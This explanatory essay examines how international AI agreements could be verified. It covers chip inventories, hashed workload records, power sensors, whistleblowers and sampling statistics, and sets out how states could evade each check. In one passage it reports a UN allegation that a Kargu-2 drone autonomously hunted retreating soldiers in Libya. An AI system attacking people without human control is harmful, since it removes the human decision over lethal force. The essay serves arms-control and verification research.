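A forbidden use may need very little computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers only activities that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months, and acknowledges that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes. A drone that recognises people can carry its computer on board. Surveillance can also fall below this threshold. A million ten-minute phone conversations come to about two billion tokens. If one H100, a widely used AI chip, can process 10,000 tokens a second with a small model, 16 of them would finish in about three and a half hours. *An International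 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the strictest treaties on AI chips, but would still allow groups of up to 16 H100s outside monitored buildings.

Inspection also exposes secrets. Someone who learned exactly how a warning system recognises missiles might work out how to deceive it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is so rare partly because inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal what a rival would need for an attack.

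### The proposed methods

In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, each state would first report its large data centres and what it runs in them. Verifiers would then have to establish that the reports are true, that the reported work is allowed, that the known data centres run nothing else, and that no other large data centres exist. A state could cheat by defeating any one of these checks.

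| Method | What it can detect | Does it exist today? | How a state could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and data-centre declarations | Chips that are missing or that nobody declared | Inspectors could start now, if governments let them in | Keep some chips off the list |
| Workload records | Gaps and contradictions in the account of what chips did | Ordinary logs do, but secure ones need more work | Describe a forbidden job as a permitted one |
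| Re-running sampled jobs | Records that do not match the work done | In research, but without a site that rival states trust | Hide changes within the permitted margin of error |
| Network monitoring | Results that leave a site without a record | As a design | Use the results inside the building |
| Power sensors | Hidden training of models | In laboratory tests | Corrupt the recordings that define normal work |
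| Intelligence gathering | Hidden sites, orders and plans | Yes | Use small buildings and few people |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything that staff know about | Yes, in other fields | Choose loyal staff and intimidate them |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an inventory in which inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none left. New chips are easier to track than old ones because very few companies can make them. But an inventory shows only where chips are, and Scher and Thiergart expect most other methods to need years of research.

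To show what the chips do, the operator would record the model, data, code and output of every job. At first, it would give the verifier only a hash of each record, a short string of characters computed from the file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. If the verifier later asks for a record, the operator must produce a file that gives the same hash, so it cannot alter the record without being detected.

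AI chips could sign these records themselves, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They mention a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020. Replacing four million insecure chips would cost about $120 billion at 2023 prices.

The verifier would then rerun a random sample of jobs in a small data centre that both sides trusted. The verifier would supply and guard the computers, while the inspected state would control everything that left the building. Ideally, the only output would be a pass or fail for each job. Three thousand such results contain 375 bytes, about three or four sentences of plain text, so a spy could extract very little.

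Repeating an AI job may not show conclusively whether the original was run as declared. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), a repeat on clean machines would not match the original bit for bit, so a different hash proves nothing. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a protocol that repeats selected blocks of work in secure hardware and accepts small numerical differences. The difficulty is deciding how much difference to accept, which *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) treats as the real limit on what such checks can prove. For example, two legitimate runs may summarise the same intelligence report in different words, and a margin wide enough to accept both summaries might also accept one to which somebody had added a name.

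### Tests and designs from 2026

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It would hash everything that went in or out and send only the hashes to the verifier. The inspected state could read the same signal through an optical splitter to confirm that nothing else was leaking. The device would also alter the timing of data packets and overwrite their spare fields, where an operator might hide a message.

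The team expects a demonstration version to take a few engineers a few months. The device would make it hard to send the result of a forbidden job out unrecorded, but it would not stop the job from running. It also relies on guards or cameras to stop people from carrying data out by hand. An intelligence agency whose analysts worked inside the building might not need to send anything out.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single AI chip. A program learned the current's pattern during permitted work and raised an alarm when the current deviated from it. The program caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among permitted jobs, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson also summarises two other tests from 2026 that distinguished training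 from other work with 97 and 98 percent accuracy, though detection fell as low as 43 percent against some disguises.

The sensor's alarm level is set using recordings of permitted work made while the operator controls the chip, so the operator could tamper with them. Kimpson added about a minute and a half of training to the half-hour of recordings. The program then missed one kind of disguised training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

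These three small experiments all looked for hidden training. A government that uses AI to select targets or track dissidents is running a trained model, which engineers call inference. Kimpson's sensor classified inference as permitted work. If an agency switched from searching for terrorists to searching for critics, the current the sensor measures would probably look the same.

### What informants can add

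Inspectors could interview staff about an agreed list of subjects, and a formal programme could protect and reward whistleblowers. National intelligence agencies could also intercept orders or recruit sources without the other state's consent. People can reveal facts that power sensors cannot detect, such as an instruction to look for opposition supporters.

Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a breach when more people know about it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a breach, there would be about a 95 percent chance that at least one would report it. With ten people, the chance would be below 10 percent. A secret search of messages might need no more than ten people, and a government would choose them for their loyalty. As AI takes over more of the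 work, even large projects may need fewer people who could report a breach.

### What random checks can prove

Suppose a state declares ten million jobs in a year and one in 1,000 breaks the rule. A random check has a 99.9 percent chance of picking a lawful job. The chance that 3,000 checks all pick lawful jobs is 0.999^3000, or about 5 percent. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

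1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95 percent.

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the total number of jobs, which makes sampling attractive for large data centres. In a similar example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks give 96 percent confidence of finding misreporting at the same rate. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for 95 percent confidence is three divided by the share of jobs that break the rule. That means 300 checks if one job in 100 breaks the rule, but three million if one in a million does.

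Random checks are therefore good at detecting repeated misuse but will probably miss a single instance. If an agency misused its model only once, to draw up a list of journalists to arrest, 3,000 checks among ten million jobs would have a 0.03 percent chance of including that job.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier recognises every breach it sees. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of catching at least one falls from 95 to 78 percent. And if it wrongly flags 1 percent of lawful jobs, it will raise about 30 false alarms and identify only one or two real breaches, which the inspected state can then dismiss as further mistakes. The verifier must choose its sample after it receives the hashes, or the operator could alter the records it knew would be examined.

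### Sites that nobody declared

The 95 percent applies only to jobs on the declared list. If a government runs all its forbidden jobs in a building it never declared, no number of checks on that list would find them.

Suppose a state can cheat at a declared site, where it has a 95 percent chance of being caught, or at a hidden site, which foreign intelligence has a 20 percent chance of finding. It will choose the hidden site, so doubling the number of random checks at declared sites would not raise the chance of detection above 20 percent.

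*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that finding hidden sites is the part most likely to fail. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is visible to satellites. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

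There may be enough untraced chips to fill many such sites. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A million H100s would fill 100 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each, or 10,000 containers of 100 chips each. Intelligence agencies can probably find more than public researchers can, but a government trying to hide a site would make that harder.

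### How much confidence each red line could offer

The table rates three proposed red lines, assuming that the states involved are rivals and cooperate only as far as a treaty requires.

| Red line | Confidence that a rival is complying | Most useful evidence beforehand | What would remain after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human decision before any nuclear launch | Low from inspection, higher from self-interest | Informants, exercises and published procedures | Command records, if they survived |
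| No autonomous attacks on people | Low for what a weapon can do, moderate for recorded attacks | Sealed records of each attack | Recordings, wreckage and witnesses |
| No mass surveillance | Very low | Query logs and whistleblowers | Logs that the government controls, and leaks |

### A human decision before nuclear launch

None of the nuclear pledges includes a method for checking compliance. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* says the pledges lack agreed definitions and accountability mechanisms, and that the nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each would put human control into practice.

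Inspections seem very unlikely to work as a check on limits on AI in nuclear command. No government is likely to let a rival examine the computers that carry its launch orders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that visits would be of little use even if they were allowed, because a determined state could disguise what its code does, and calls such limits "fundamentally unverifiable". Random checks would not help either, because the breach would be a single connection between a computer and the launch system, and on an ordinary day that connection would leave no trace in the logs.

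Informants have a better record. In 1993, after talking to Soviet specialists, the American analyst Bruce Blair publicly described the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which had been in service for several years. His account came too late to influence any Cold War negotiation, but it revealed how far the Soviet Union had automated retaliation and where it had kept people involved.

Governments could also volunteer evidence, for example by inviting observers to an exercise in which crews authenticate an order, or by releasing the records of an old false alarm. In November 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, which then displayed what looked like a real attack. A person has to look beyond the sensor data to recognise such an error, and the records of a similar incident could show who did so and how long it took. These records would be persuasive, though the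 government would choose which incidents to release.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) is more hopeful about agreements on AI and nuclear weapons. It argues that because of AI's commercial origins, the standards for testing it are already partly public, so governments can refer to them without exposing secret programmes. For example, two nuclear powers could promise to test their warning software to the same published standard. Each would know what the other had promised, though neither could confirm that the other had done it.

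### No autonomous attacks on people

ICRAC, a group of experts on military robots, wrote in a 2018 working paper on autonomous weapons that it is "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option. The alternative is to check afterwards whether a person controlled each attack. Altmann describes a way to do that check, which he and the physicist Mark Gubrud first proposed in 2013.

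When an operator orders a drone to fire, the control station records the operator's screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and the commander. The drone separately records the moment it fired. Each computes a hash of its own record and adds the time. The control station also sends its hash to the drone to prove that they were in contact during the attack. An international body collects the hashes, while the army keeps the recordings. Months later, when the information no longer affects the fighting, the body selects some attacks at random and others because something looked suspicious, asks for their recordings, and compares them with the hashes.

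Most of the technology exists, and armies already routinely record their remote attacks, but the complete system still needs development and testing. It could also cover decision-support software, with a sealed, timed record of each target an officer approved. These records would reveal if an officer had approved fifty targets in ten minutes, an average of one every 12 seconds. If one attack in 100 lacked a proper decision, an inspector who examined 300 records would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such attack.

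A hash shows that nobody has altered a recording since the attack, but it does not show that the operator thought about the decision. An army could keep some drones out of the scheme, and their attacks would leave no hash. Altmann designed the scheme for a rule that a person must control every attack by an uncrewed weapon. A ban only on autonomous attacks on people would still allow a weapon to attack a radar on its own, so the recordings would also have to show what the weapon was aiming at.

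Investigators may find evidence on the battlefield of attacks that an army did not record. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human and swarms too large for operators to direct. Investigators can also examine crashed drones. A drone that cannot receive commands probably chose its own target, and one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. Flight logs and stored images may show more, unless the drone encrypts its data or destroys itself.

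This kind of evidence is often inconclusive. In 2021 a UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it that way, but acknowledged that Turkish drones were capable of it.

A secure device inside each drone might one day check the drone's decisions directly, or even block forbidden ones. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) calls the idea "still quite speculative". If the device could only report, the drone's owner could end the checks at any time. A device that blocked forbidden attacks would give a stronger guarantee, but someone would first have to translate the treaty into rules that a machine can test.

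### No mass surveillance

In one step of the framework that Baker and colleagues propose, the verifier assesses what kinds of data a model has processed. For surveillance, this would mean examining the messages or camera images that a state had collected. The check would intrude on people's privacy, and a rival would learn whom the state's spies were watching.

A confidential test could return only a yes or a no, but someone would have to write the test. If an agency labelled a search for peaceful critics as counter-terrorism, re-running the search would reproduce the result without revealing the breach, which would lie in the mislabelling and in what officials did with the names.

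Domestic inspectors are better placed than foreign ones to check compliance because some of them already have access to intelligence agencies. They could require a log of every AI search, including the instructions, the legal grounds and the number of people whose data it covered. Friendly countries could also hold hashes of each other's logs. If New Zealand's agencies gave hashes of their logs to Canada's inspectors, the inspectors could detect a deleted entry without being able to read the searches. These measures would not protect people in countries without independent inspectors, where AI surveillance may be most dangerous.

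Outsiders would depend mainly on leaks to learn of a breach. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records became public only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, gave documents to journalists. Judges and members of Congress had known about it for years and had kept it secret.

### Is an unverifiable rule worth having?

A rule that foreigners cannot check may still change what happens inside a government. A military lawyer can cite it, and an engineer can refuse to build a system that would break it. A leak also does more damage when it reveals a broken promise rather than an unpopular policy. Kallenborn similarly does not expect imperfect checks on autonomous weapons to deter every use, but thinks they could strengthen norms and discourage the most egregious cases. Early rules would also give armies a reason to build sealed records into new systems.

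Opponents argue that such rules give cheaters an advantage. Altmann warns that a state that secretly kept a banned weapon could use it against more honest partners, and that fear of this could lead honest states to keep the weapon too. Cheating is also more likely to be exposed in a country with a free press, independent courts and inspectors, so the same promise restrains such a country more than it restrains a closed rival.

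A simple model shows when cheating pays. Let G be what a government gains by cheating undetected, P the penalty if it is caught, and d the chance of detection. If a government that is caught also loses the gain, cheating pays when

(1 − d) × G > d × P.

A penalty of about one nineteenth of the gain from a violation is enough to deter it when the chance of detection is 95 percent, but the penalty would have to be 19 times the gain if that chance were 5 percent.

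For a nuclear launch, G is close to zero or negative, because a leader who lets a computer start a nuclear war gives up control over the country's survival. A rule against this can therefore hold without inspectors. A government that tracks its critics with AI may gain a great deal, but little military advantage over states that keep their promise. Those states can accept a limit on domestic surveillance without much fear that rivals will exploit it, though the limit won't protect citizens of a state that cheats. They would have more to lose from a limit on foreign intelligence.

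The case against unverifiable rules is strongest for autonomous weapons. An army that secretly let its drones choose human targets might win battles against one that did not, and diplomatic penalties would seem small by comparison. Sealed attack records would be most valuable here, because they could make detection more likely without requiring an army to show its enemies its software.
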